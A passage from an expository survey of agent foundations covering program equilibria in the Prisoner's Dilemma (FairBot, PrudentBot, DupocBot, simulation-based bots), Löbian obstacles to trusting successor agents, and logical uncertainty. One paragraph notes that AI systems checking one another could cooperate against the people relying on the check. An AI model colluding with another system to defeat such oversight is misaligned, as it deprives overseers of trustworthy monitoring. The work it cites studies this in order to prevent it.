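The match between PrudentBot and FairBot shows why PrudentBot needs PA+1. PrudentBot needs a proof that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only if PA proves that DefectBot cooperates. PA refutes that sentence, so PA could prove it only if PA were inconsistent. "FairBot defects against DefectBot" is therefore equivalent to ¬□⊥, the consistency of PA. PA cannot prove its own consistency, but PA+1 has it as an axiom. PA also proves that PA+1 proves FairBot defects against DefectBot, so this check can be taken as passed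 when reasoning in PA. The remaining condition is "PrudentBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that FairBot does", and the argument for two FairBots applies.

If PrudentBot used PA for both checks, it would defect against FairBot and against itself. Using PA+1 for both doesn't work either. "PrudentBot defects against DefectBot" would then be equivalent to the consistency of PA+1, which PA+1 cannot prove, so two PrudentBots would defect against each other. The DefectBot check has to use a stronger system than the other check.

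Barasz and colleagues proved that PrudentBot's use of a third program, or something like it, is necessary for defecting against CooperateBot while provably cooperating with FairBot. All four programs in the table are modal agents, whose actions depend only on which statements are provable about the opponent's behavior, either against the agent itself or against simpler modal agents. Consider a modal agent X that uses only its opponent's behavior against X, and suppose PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with X. PA proves the same about CooperateBot, so X must treat the two alike and cooperate with both.

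A computer can use the chain of worlds from the previous section to work out the outcome of any match between two modal agents, and Barasz and colleagues checked their results with such a program. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it can respond differently to two programs that behave identically.

No program, including PrudentBot, is the best possible. For example, TrollBot cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot, so it rewards programs for cooperating with an opponent that always defects. More generally, if two modal agents behave differently against some modal agent, there is another modal agent that cooperates with the first and defects against the second. Barasz and colleagues thought that programs like TrollBot would be rare in practice, but they could not turn this idea into a useful definition of the best modal agent.

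### Proof searches with a budget

A real program has to stop searching at some point. Write □ₖφ for "φ has a proof of at most k characters". Critch's version of FairBot, which he later renamed DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation"), uses this bounded form:

```
def DupocBot(k, X):
    if "X(DupocBot(k)) = C" has a proof of at most k characters: return C
    return D
```

For large enough k, two copies cooperate with each other. It seems that they should defect, because each needs a proof that the other will find a proof, and so on, until both searches run out of budget. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the copies would do, and none of them at first gave the right answer for a valid reason.

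The reason is a bounded version of Löb's theorem. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let □_f(k) p(k) mean that p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters. If f grows fast enough and the formal system proves that □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for every k, then it also proves p(k) for all k above some threshold. If ℰ(n) characters are enough to prove that a given n-character proof exists, then f(k) must grow faster than ℰ(c · log k) for every constant c. Critch expected ℰ to be roughly linear in a well-designed system, in which case f(k) = k grows much faster than necessary.

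The proof follows the unbounded one and counts characters. It starts from a sentence ψ(k) equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)", where g grows faster than log k but more slowly than f. The argument then gives a single proof, of fixed length, that ψ(k) holds for all large k. Proving ψ(k) for a particular k only requires adding a line containing that number, which takes about log k binary digits to write. So once k is large enough, the proof fits into g(k) characters, and p(k) follows.

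For DupocBot, p(k) is "DupocBot(k) cooperates with itself". If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, the program finds it and cooperates, which makes p(k) true. The system can prove this implication for all k, so the theorem applies. Critch extended the result to pairs of different programs with different budgets. Roughly, each program must cooperate whenever it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates, and its budget must allow for the length of the opponent's code.

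The theorem guarantees that a threshold exists but doesn't give its size. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists finding the size as one of the field's open problems. The question is how many symbols the shortest proof of P needs, given a proof of □P → P with k symbols. A programmer could use a polynomial bound with explicit constants to set DupocBot's budget. Levine suggests starting with a weak formal system and two specific programs, and tabulating the smallest budgets at which they cooperate.

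### Machine-checked results and the cases they leave open

The most detailed study of these bounded programs is *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* by Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026). They worked in PA with names for the two actions, and proved that the work of verifying a proof inside this system grows at most as a polynomial of degree 16 in the proof's length. Critch expected linear growth, but a polynomial in log k is still much smaller than k, so the bounded theorem holds, though the threshold remains unknown.

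They also settled the match between DupocBot and CupodBot ("Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection"), which Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell had left open in 2022. CupodBot is DupocBot with C and D swapped throughout its code. The formal system treats the two actions symmetrically, so swapping C and D throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length. Swapping them in both programs therefore doesn't change which proof searches succeed, but it flips each program's action.

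But this exchange also turns DupocBot into CupodBot and vice versa, so it produces the same match with the players' positions swapped. CupodBot's action must therefore be the opposite of DupocBot's. DupocBot is unexploitable, so it never cooperates while its opponent defects. It follows that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, at every budget. The argument needs a system that is exactly symmetric in C and D, and Duclaux and colleagues designed theirs to have this symmetry.

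They also found a mistake in the 2022 paper. One of its programs defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". This program defects against every opponent, but the paper claimed that it cooperates with CooperateBot. If there were a proof that the program defects, the if-then sentence would be provable because its first half would be false, and so the program would defect. Löb's theorem then implies that the program does defect.

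Duclaux and colleagues formalized all of this in Lean, building on Saitou and Noguchi's library. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines in about two months. Lean checks every proof, so a reader only has to examine the statements and the ten definitions behind them. They write that the closest earlier work was a 2026 library by Berns, which formalizes Barasz and colleagues' modal agents in Lean with no limits on proof length.

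The matches that remain open all involve a program that must prove, within its budget, that another program's search fails. The system can always prove such a fact, but the proof may be too long for the budget, as with the sentences in the previous section whose proofs are all enormous. For example, a program could be written to cooperate if it finds a proof of at most k characters that it defects, and to defect otherwise. This program defects, but every proof that it does is longer than k characters.

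An example of an open match is DupocBot against a program that searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. Against DupocBot this search fails, so the program cooperates. DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove that the search fails, using no more characters than the search was allowed. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if DupocBot succeeds, the system can prove "no proof of at most n characters ends in a contradiction" in roughly n characters. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that any proof of that statement needs at least n^ε characters for some positive ε, but nobody knows whether about n characters are enough.

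This problem affects PrudentBot more than FairBot. Barasz and colleagues expected all their theorems to carry over to bounded programs with suitable parameters. Duclaux and colleagues gave PrudentBot the same budget k for both of its checks, so whether it cooperates with itself or with DupocBot depends on the open problem. A far larger budget for the DefectBot check might restore cooperation, much as PA+1 does in the unbounded case.

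### Payor's lemma

*Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2023) proves that such programs cooperate by using a lemma due to James Payor in place of Löb's theorem: if PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then PA ⊢ x. The proof takes six lines.

1. x → (□x → x). This is a tautology.
2. □x → □(□x → x). Apply necessitation and distribution to line 1.
3. □(□x → x) → x. This is the hypothesis.
4. □x → x. Chain lines 2 and 3.
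5. □(□x → x). Apply necessitation to line 4.
6. x. Combine lines 3 and 5.

The proof needs neither a self-referential sentence ψ nor internal necessitation (□φ → □□φ). Critch counts about 18 lines in the corresponding argument when it includes a proof of Löb's theorem.

Critch applies Payor's lemma to groups. Let E be "everyone cooperates", and suppose each member cooperates if it can prove that E is true if every member can prove E. If □ now means "every member can prove", these policies together imply □(□E → E) → E. E is then provable by Payor's lemma, so everyone cooperates.

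Demski (2025), in *Comparing Payor & Löb*, reads □x as belief in x, □x → x as the reliability of that belief, and □(□x → x) as trust. Löb's theorem then means that trust in x implies belief in x. Payor's lemma means that if trust in x provably implies x, then x is provable. Within PA the lemma adds no new conclusions, because its hypothesis implies □x → x (line 4), from which Löb's theorem also gives x. But Payor's proof uses fewer assumptions about □, so it works for some notions of belief to which Löb's theorem does not apply. Demski hopes these will include probabilistic belief.

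The lemma also suggests a different FairBot. Let A be "this program cooperates" and B "its opponent cooperates". The new program cooperates if it can prove that B would follow from a proof of A, so A ↔ □(□A → B). *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) uses possible worlds to show that two such programs cooperate. Suppose A is false at some world. Then there is an accessible world where □A is true and B is false. Since B is false there, the opponent's definition, B ↔ □(□B → A), gives a further accessible world where A is false. But □A was true one step earlier, so A must also be true at this world, a contradiction. This argument needs to go only two worlds deep, whereas the author's attempt with the original FairBot had to go four.

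However, a comment on *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* proves that the new program behaves exactly like the old one. A is equivalent to a sentence that begins with □, so internal necessitation gives A → □A, and so □A → □□A. If A is true, then □(□A → B) and □□A are both true, and distribution gives □B. Conversely, □B implies □(□A → B), which is equivalent to A. So A ↔ □B, which is FairBot's definition. Payor's lemma simplifies the proof of cooperation but doesn't make any new pair of programs cooperate.

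It doesn't remove the need for consistency assumptions either. Proving that the 2026 post's new FairBot defects against DefectBot requires assuming that the proof system is consistent, and a PrudentBot built in the same style runs into the difficulty that PA+1 was meant to solve.

### Proof strength, transparency and simulation

Demski objects that cooperation through Löb's theorem depends too much on which formal systems the programs use. Someone who is confident that both PA and PA+1 are sound shouldn't care much which one a program searches, yet the choice can decide whether two programs cooperate. For example, one variant of FairBot cooperates if PA is consistent and PA proves that its opponent cooperates. This is the simplest member of a family that Barasz and colleagues call WaitFairBot. PA is consistent, so the extra condition ought to make no difference. But to cooperate with this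 variant, FairBot would have to prove in PA that the variant cooperates, and such a proof would also prove PA's consistency. PA can't prove its own consistency, so both programs defect. If FairBot searches PA+1 instead, both cooperate.

Two ordinary FairBots cooperate even when they use different systems, and a stronger system for PrudentBot's DefectBot check only adds to the programs PrudentBot can cooperate with. However, Barasz and colleagues state that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot cannot cooperate with some members of the WaitFairBot family. So a programmer can choose a stronger system, but not one that is strong enough for every opponent.

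In practice, players rarely see each other's source code, and Barasz and colleagues themselves called the perfectly reliable exchange of code artificial. Duclaux and colleagues tested how much of the code the programs need to see. In their model, each program receives a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be. It cooperates if the opponents it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least α, its level of caution. They measured transparency, from 0 to 1, as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this distribution removes. They then simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs became more common, using eight programs that included DupocBot, CupodBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot.

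With α = 0.8 and signals based on how programs behave, the share of populations reaching full cooperation jumped from none to all as transparency rose from 0.47 to 0.48. With α = 0.5 the threshold was only 0.14, and with α = 1 only full transparency was enough. These figures assume that the searches in the open matches fail. They also come from one small set of programs, so the exact thresholds have little general meaning. But they show that cooperation between programs can survive considerable uncertainty about the opponent.

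The kind of information the signal reveals matters, as well as the amount. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if each player can always substitute a program that looks the same to the opponent but takes any action the player likes, then the only stable outcomes are those of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. Such a substitution is possible, for example, if a player can only test the opponent's program on certain inputs, because the opponent can submit a program that behaves well on those inputs and defects on all others.

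Duclaux and colleagues study these conditions partly to prevent cooperation. Some AI safety methods have one system check another, and these methods fail if the two systems cooperate against the people relying on the check.

Simulation may do the same job with less logic. A program could run its opponent and copy what it does, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a solution in 2019, which is to cooperate without simulating some small fraction ε of the time:

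```
def GroundedFairBot(X):
    with probability ε: return C
    otherwise: return X(GroundedFairBot)
```

When two copies meet, the chain of simulations stops after 1/ε calls on average, and the last call returns C, so every earlier call does too. A player who submits DefectBot instead gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 2ε. If ε is below one half, this is less than the 2 the player would get from mutual cooperation, so there is no reason to switch. In 2025, Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer worked out which equilibria such programs can reach. According to Levine, supporters of these programs consider simulation more robust and easier to understand than the Löbian approach.

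Simulation is more practical than proof search. It needs no shared formal system, so the choice between PA and PA+1 doesn't arise, and it takes far less computation than searching all proofs up to a useful length. Duclaux and colleagues call that search computationally impractical, and they determined DupocBot's actions by proving theorems about it rather than by running it. However, GroundedFairBot is slightly vulnerable because it cooperates with DefectBot a fraction ε of the time. A smaller ε reduces this loss but makes the chains of simulations longer. DupocBot is deterministic and loses nothing to DefectBot.

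Simulation and proof can also work together. One of the eight programs in Duclaux and colleagues' experiments simulates its opponent playing against CooperateBot and copies the opponent's move. This program cooperates with DupocBot once the proof budget is large enough.

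## Trusting a successor: soundness proofs, ordinals and large cardinals

FairBot needs a proof about only one move by its opponent, but an agent that builds a successor or rewrites its own code needs a guarantee about every decision the new program will make. If the successor is smarter, the agent can't get this guarantee by working out those decisions in advance, because then it would already be as smart as the successor. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle in a 2013 paper on tiling agents, which are agents that approve of building others like themselves. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of military software. Programmers could use existing methods to verify that a drone obeys its rules of engagement, but an AI commanding a war would devise strategies that nobody had thought to check.

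Standard planning methods violate the Vingean principle because an agent that compares two plans by expected utility first has to work out what it would do at each later stage. When MIRI announced a 2015 report on Vingean reflection, it conceded that real agents probably won't act only on formal proofs, but it considered proofs the best available model of abstract reasoning about a successor.

### The Löbian obstacle

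Consider an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file, but can replace itself with an updated version. The example comes from Fallenstein and Kumar's *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015). Let Safe(b) be the sentence "if the system does b now, nothing ever overwrites the file". The system acts only on proofs:

```
def agent():
    for action in options:
        if PA proves "Safe(action)": return action
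    return "wait"
```

Assume that waiting is harmless, and ignore the limits on proof search for now. One of the options is to hand over control to a successor that runs the same code. To approve this, the agent has to prove that whatever the successor does is safe. For each action b, it would like to reason in PA as follows:

1. If the successor does b, then □Safe(b). This follows from the successor's code.
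2. □Safe(b) → Safe(b), because the successor's proofs are trustworthy.
3. If the successor does b, then Safe(b).

The argument fails at line 2. By Löb's theorem, PA proves □Safe(b) → Safe(b) only if it proves Safe(b). The agent would therefore need its own safety proof for every action its successor might take, which the Vingean principle rules out. The agent also cannot prove that the successor will never find a safety proof for an unsafe action, because PA cannot prove ¬□φ for any φ, by the second incompleteness theorem.

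*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a milder case with the same cause. A machine builds an assistant that proves theorems for it in the formal system the machine itself uses. When the assistant reports that it has proved A, the machine can't conclude A from the report. It has to check every line of the proof, although it can predict the result. The same problem arises without an assistant. The machine may have a short proof that a proof of A exists, but be unable to conclude A because the proof of A is too long for anyone to write down.

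### Weaker successors and longer ladders

An agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker system. For a goal like protecting the file, it only has to know that the successor's system is consistent. Suppose a system T that extends PA proves that nothing ever overwrites the file, but something overwrites it at step n. T also proves that something overwrites the file, since it can prove this from the first n steps, so T is inconsistent. An agent using PA+1 can therefore approve a successor that uses PA, an agent using PA+2 can approve one that uses PA+1, and so on. More complicated goals require reflection principles, the sentences □φ → φ, where □ means provability in the successor's system.

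This repair has two drawbacks. Each successor can prove less than its parent, which is the wrong direction for an agent trying to improve itself. An agent that starts with PA+100 can also have at most 100 generations of descendants.

Ordinals allow a longer sequence of theories, which starts with PA and adds reflection principles at each step, through the finite stages to T_ω, T_ω+1 and beyond. The consistency statements were added to ZFC in the same way. Alan Turing studied such sequences in 1939 and Solomon Feferman in 1962. An agent that uses T_ω can approve a successor at any finite stage, for example stage 1,000, but after that its line has only 1,000 generations left. A line that starts at stage ω + ω can make such a choice twice. Every line still ends after finitely many steps, because no sequence of ordinals can descend forever, but the first agent doesn't have to fix the number in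 advance.

In 2016 the funder Open Philanthropy had twelve anonymous reviewers assess recent MIRI papers. One asked why an agent couldn't simply add reflection axioms up to any finite depth. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, replied that this helps in a sense, but that MIRI's researchers wanted to understand why the best models of abstract reasoning can't handle self-trust. He said they weren't planning to run arithmetical agents, so choosing a large finite depth wasn't their problem.

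### Chains that never end

The systems in a line of agents don't have to come from a ladder of ordinals. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay showed that there is an endless sequence T₀, T₁, T₂, … in which each system proves the next one consistent. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) gives the exact result. A program can list such a sequence in which every system is a sound extension of PA. But if a program lists an endless sequence of consistent systems, PA can't prove that each one proves the next one consistent.

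Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, have a short proof of the negative half. Let D be the sentence "some program lists a sequence of extensions of PA such that the first is consistent, each proves the next one consistent, and PA proves that they do". Now reason in PA with D as an extra axiom:

1. Take a sequence T₀, T₁, T₂, … of the kind that D describes.
2. Drop T₀. T₀ proves that T₁ is consistent, and it proves the rest of D's conditions for the shortened sequence because PA does.
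3. So T₀ proves D.
4. T₀ is consistent and extends PA, so PA with D added is consistent.

PA with D has thus proved its own consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent, so D is false.

Endless trust is therefore possible for a line of agents that only have to protect a file, but PA can't verify a general recipe for it. Łełyk and Walsh note that the known examples depend on self-reference or other special tricks.

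Stronger forms of trust rule out even these examples. A system is 1-consistent if it is consistent with every true sentence of the form "for all x, …", where a program can check the part after the quantifier. It is 2-consistent if it is consistent with every true sentence of the form "for all x there is a y such that …", where a program can again check the part after the quantifiers. Pakhomov and Walsh proved that no program can list an endless sequence of 2-consistent systems in which each proves the next one 2-consistent. Such sequences do exist for 1-consistency. Every sound system is 2-consistent, so any endless computable sequence of sound systems must include one that doesn't prove the next one 2-consistent.

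In an infinite sequence of unsound systems, each system can trust everything the next one proves. Łełyk and Walsh reproduce a construction of such a sequence by Albert Visser that uses ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. Tₙ contains reflection principles for Tₙ₊₁ if no number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF. Otherwise, Tₙ is only a weak base system. If ZF is consistent, the second case never occurs, so each system trusts the next. All the systems are then consistent, but they are unsound because each one proves that ZF is inconsistent. PA with □⊥ added as an axiom is unsound in the same way.

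### The procrastination paradox

The repair known as Marcello's Waterfall, after Herreshoff, gives agents an endless chain of trust. It fails on a simple task. An agent wants someone in its line to press a button, and doesn't care when. Each day the agent in charge can press the button or leave it to the next day's agent, and it prefers to wait if it can prove that waiting works. Let P be the sentence "someone presses the button on some day". The agent on day n reasons in Tₙ:

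1. Tomorrow's agent will either press the button or wait.
2. If it presses the button, P is true.
3. If it waits, Tₙ₊₁ proves that waiting leads to P. Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁, so P is true.
4. Waiting therefore leads to P.

So the agent waits. The next day's agent reasons in the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

P means that a search through the days succeeds. The agents' systems prove P although it is false, so they are not sound. An agent with a sound system can't make this mistake, because its proof that waiting works would have to be correct. An agent that fully trusted its own system would go wrong even without successors. It would prove □P → P, and so by Löb's theorem it would prove P without considering the button.

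A commenter on *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* calls the problem infinite buck-passing and suggests discounting as a solution. If the agent values a later press less than an earlier one, endless delay is worth almost nothing. But the commenter doubts that all goals should discount the far future, because that implies a wonderful civilization that ends after some number of steps is almost as good as one that goes on forever.

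### Trust with a countdown

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also proposed parametric polymorphism, which lets parent and successor use exactly the same system. Add to the language of PA a constant κ that stands for some natural number, without specifying which. Call the enlarged system T, and give it this axiom for every formula φ:

if κ > 0 and T proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

This is slightly weaker than trusting T's own proofs, because the conclusion is about κ − 1 rather than κ. By induction, T is sound whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axioms are true because their condition fails. If all of T's theorems are true when κ is n, the new axioms are true when κ is n + 1.

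The agent now does b if T proves that b keeps the file safe for the next κ steps. Suppose it considers handing control to a successor that uses T and takes over one step later. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. If κ is greater than 0, the successor acts only if T proves that its action is safe for κ steps, and the new axiom then implies that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps. Adding the handover step gives κ steps. T can prove all of this, so the agent approves the successor, and the successor can approve another in the same way. Since T is sound for every value of κ, the file is safe for any number of steps, and therefore forever.

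According to a comment on *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, no later agent can discover that κ has run out, because no agent ever learns anything about κ, and the system proves that such agents can always approve successors.

The countdown also makes the agent press the button. Suppose the goal is that someone presses it within κ days. If κ is 0, the agent has to press it today. T cannot prove that κ is greater than 0, so the agent can't justify waiting and presses the button today.

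A summary of a MIRI workshop, *Vingean Reflection*, lists cases that this approach, later renamed model polymorphism, does not handle. In one, the imitation problem, an agent faces a difficult decision and sees that a copy of itself in the same situation has worked out what to do. Imitating the copy would save time, but the agent trusts copies only about the future, not about the decision at hand. In another, the notebook problem, an agent proves a difficult theorem φ and writes it down because its memory is full. A week later it reads the note and learns that it once proved φ, but it can't conclude φ.

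A commenter on the summary thinks the agent is right not to imitate. If the agent were willing to imitate, a reliable predictor could get it to take any action b by telling it that it was about to do b, because the agent would infer that b must be safe. The summary's answer was to restrict the problem to copies that made the decision on their own.

The summary also describes agents with strict safety requirements that want to destroy themselves because they can't prove they will stay safe. Agents using Marcello's Waterfall avoid this only by rewriting themselves each time they examine their own code, while model polymorphism lets an agent stay as it is.

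### Inaccessible cardinals in a theorem prover

PA is a small system, and trusting it requires few assumptions. Software verification often uses stronger logics, and proving one of them sound requires a still stronger system, so set theory becomes relevant in its own right.

An uncountable cardinal μ is inaccessible if it has two further properties:

- A set with fewer than μ members has fewer than μ subsets.
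- Combining fewer than μ sets, each with fewer than μ members, gives a set with fewer than μ members.

In other words, one can't reach μ from below by taking all subsets or by combining sets.

Such a cardinal μ provides a model of ZFC, a collection of sets in which all of ZFC's axioms are true. To build it, we start with the empty set and form all subsets of what exists so far at each stage. At limit stages such as ω, we collect everything from the earlier stages, and we stop at stage μ. The collection contains an infinite set, because μ is uncountable and the natural numbers appear at stage ω. It also contains the set of all subsets of any member x, because that set appears at most a few stages after x.

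The hardest axiom to check is replacement, which requires that if a function assigns a set to each member of x, the assigned sets together form a set. By the first property, x has fewer than μ members. Each assigned set appears at some stage before μ, and by the second property, fewer than μ such stages have an upper bound below μ. So one stage before μ contains all the assigned sets, and the set of them appears at the next stage. The other axioms are easy to check. Since valid proofs preserve truth, every theorem of ZFC is true in this collection, so the existence of an inaccessible cardinal implies that ZFC is consistent.

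Fallenstein and Kumar used this in HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic (HOL). They worked in an outer copy of the logic and proved things about an inner copy. They assumed that some collection in the outer logic has inaccessible size, which gives a model of set theory and hence a model of inner HOL. Kumar and others had already proved that the theorems of inner HOL are true in every model. Fallenstein and Kumar added about 1,800 lines of code that take a sentence φ and produce a proof that φ has the same truth value in the model as outside it. Together these results give "if inner HOL proves φ, then φ" for any φ that does not mention the large collection.

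This is trust in a weaker system again, since the inner proofs may not assume that an inaccessible cardinal exists. With n + 1 inaccessibles, each larger than the one before, one can trust proofs that assume n of them. To let the operating system replace itself without limit, Fallenstein and Kumar combined this ladder with a countdown. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, together with any later versions it permits, behaves safely for t updates. The current version installs v only if it has a proof of this sentence:

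for every t, if there are t nested inaccessibles, then Safe(t, v).

HOL4 can then conclude that for every t, if there are t + 1 nested inaccessibles, then Safe(t, v). The update just made uses up the extra inaccessible. At the top level, one still has to assume that for every t there are t nested inaccessibles. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that this holds in some model if there is a Mahlo cardinal. A Mahlo cardinal is, among other things, an inaccessible cardinal μ with μ inaccessibles below it. Assuming a Mahlo cardinal is much stronger than necessary, but set theorists often do it.

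One of Open Philanthropy's reviewers objected that the paper doesn't verify any actual self-updating program, and that nobody seemed to have built a working proof checker inside HOL, which such a program would need. Soares agreed, and wrote that the follow-on project was going slowly because HOL needed more development. Milawa, an existing theorem prover, lets users replace its entire proof checker if they prove that the new checker accepts only what the old one could already prove. That proof needs no large cardinals, but the requirement prevents an upgrade from ever moving to a stronger logic.

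Most of agent foundations uses little or no set theory. Modal agents need only PA and a few consistency statements, and parametric polymorphism works in PA with one extra constant. One forum answer says set theory has no application in the field at all, but Fallenstein and Kumar's paper and the ordinals in the ladder of systems are counterexamples. Large cardinals matter when the logic to be trusted is itself about as strong as set theory. So far they have supported one demonstration and no working self-modifying system.

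### Acting on assertibility

Weaver tries to avoid the ladder altogether by changing what entitles a machine to act. Treating a proof of □A, □□A and so on as just as good as a proof of A solves the notebook problem, but it doesn't cover every case in which the machine should be free to act. Suppose the machine proves "A or □A" without proving either half. It should be free to act, since A is true either way. Or it may prove that each of A(0), A(1), A(2), … is provable without being able to prove that A(n) holds for every n. Erasing every box isn't an option either, because PA proves □¬□⊥ → □⊥, and erasing the outer boxes would turn this into the claim that PA is inconsistent.

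Weaver's solution adds a predicate for assertibility. A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it, which need not be a proof in any particular formal system. The most important axiom, called capture, is that A implies that A is assertible. Other axioms relate assertibility to "and", "or" and "for all". For example, if A(n) is assertible for every n, then "A(n) for every n" is assertible. Weaver leaves out the converse of capture, and doesn't assume that every sentence is either assertible or not.

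These omissions block the usual derivation of a contradiction from the liar paradox. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L holds, then by capture it is assertible, which contradicts L. So L is false. In ordinary logic it would follow that L is assertible, and the converse of capture would then make L true, but Weaver's system allows neither step.

Weaver adds these axioms to a sound system that extends PA, along with the statement that all of the system's axioms are assertible, and proves that the resulting system can show, in a single sentence, that everything it proves is assertible. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because the system infers only "A is assertible" from "A is provable", and not A itself. The system also never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible. A machine that acts whenever it proves that A is assertible can handle both "A or □A"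 and the case of infinitely many provable instances.

It is less clear that this helps with successors. The workshop summary *Vingean Reflection* discusses the simpler form of Weaver's proposal, where an agent accepts a sentence with any number of boxes in front of it, and concludes that it solves neither the imitation problem nor the original Löbian obstacle. An agent can prove that its copy found a safety proof with some number of boxes, but it can't prove which number by observing the copy.

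*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead proposes replacing the usual axioms for knowledge and belief, which conflict with Löb's theorem. It constructs two logics that avoid the conflict.

### Newer work on tiling

Recent work on tiling has moved from proofs toward expected utility. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* examines when an agent that maximizes expected utility would see no benefit in modifying itself, if it knows only roughly what its future self will choose. An error of ε in that knowledge adds at most ε to the apparent benefit of a modification. However, the bound has to hold for every modification the agent considers, and the agent tiles in the long run only if the error shrinks to zero as it learns.

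Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, argues that better verification tools and large language models make it worth reconsidering programs that inspect and change themselves, provided that each change comes with a proof. For most changes, a fixed checker can examine the proofs, which avoids the Löbian obstacle. The obstacle returns if a program may also change the checker or its logic. A commenter on *Seeking collaborators*, a post about Demski's research on tiling, suggests ruling this out by keeping part of the learning algorithm fixed. The rest could still become very capable, and the fixed part might make it easier to show that the system has desirable properties.

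### Do other agents face the obstacle?

Several of Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted that the obstacle matters in practice. One expected AI systems to reason heuristically and use logic when it is useful, rather than make decisions by proving theorems. Another thought the problem would probably not arise for probabilistic reasoners that judge their own reliability as people do, from evidence such as their track record.

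Soares agreed with much of this and added that people mostly manage to trust themselves, but did not think that heuristics solve the problem. Soares argued that a heuristic approximating a method that wouldn't work probably won't work well either, and that self-reference causes trouble outside logic too. The workshop summary gives some evidence for the second point. It reports that an early system by Paul Christiano, which assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, falls into a version of the procrastination paradox. The first point is weaker, because a heuristic reasoner need not be approximating a search for proofs.

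Both sides expected people to build the first smarter-than-human systems without a principled understanding of how those systems reason. Soares thought the real disagreement was over two claims, both of which Soares accepted: that aligning such systems without that understanding would be very hard, and that basic research could influence which kind of system people build first. On self-trust, Soares expected progress from replacing proofs with probabilities, and pointed to a forthcoming paper on logical induction.

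## Assigning probabilities to mathematical statements

An agent that relies only on proofs cannot act on a mathematical statement until it has proved the statement. Probabilities would let the agent act sooner, but ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematics.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) describes a computer with an input wire and an output wire. Someone who knows exactly which program it runs may still be unsure of its output. The input may depend on a coin toss they didn't see. Or they may know the input but not have worked out the result, for example if the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. Thinking alone can resolve only the second kind of uncertainty.

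Probability theory can represent uncertainty about a coin flip, but not about an unknown digit of π. By its laws, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7", and suppose φ is true. Then φ is provable in arithmetic, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies φ, and anyone who obeys the laws must be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. If φ is false, the same goes for ¬φ. A reasoner who obeys the laws of probability must therefore know every digit of π and every other provable fact. This requirement is called logical omniscience, and I. J. Good noticed the problem in 1950.

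The usual argument for obeying these laws is that anyone who breaks them is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair by that person's own probabilities but together guarantee a loss. However, a bookmaker who has computed the digit can make a Dutch book against anyone who hasn't. Avoiding every Dutch book would take omniscience, so a theory for limited reasoners has to use a weaker standard.

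### Coherent probabilities and their approximations

One approach treats the omniscient reasoner as an ideal and asks how closely a program can approximate it. In 1964 Haim Gaifman described the ideal exactly. For a theory such as PA, an assignment P of probabilities to sentences is coherent if it meets three conditions:

- P(φ) = 1 if PA proves φ.
- P(φ) = 0 if PA proves ¬φ.
- P(φ ∨ ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) if PA proves that φ and ψ are not both true.

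Gaifman showed that every coherent assignment comes from a probability distribution over the complete consistent theories that extend PA. Each of these theories settles every sentence, and P(φ) is the total probability of the theories that contain φ. A coherent assignment can give probability 0.7 to a sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes, such as "the proof-searching agent never returns". But it must give probability 0 or 1 to any statement about the value of a particular digit of π, because PA proves or refutes every such statement.

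No program can compute a coherent assignment. If one could, it could go through all sentences one by one and keep either the sentence or its negation, whichever is more probable in combination with everything kept so far. The kept sentences would always have positive joint probability, so they would never contradict PA. The program would therefore list a complete consistent extension of PA, which the incompleteness theorem rules out.

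A program can still compute a sequence of assignments that converges to a coherent one. Abram Demski gave an example in 2012. His process draws random sentences one after another, with short ones more likely, and keeps each sentence that is consistent with those already kept. P(φ) is the probability that the process eventually keeps φ. No program can decide consistency, but a program can search longer and longer for contradictions and correct its earlier mistakes. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes a variant that draws random programs instead of random sentences.

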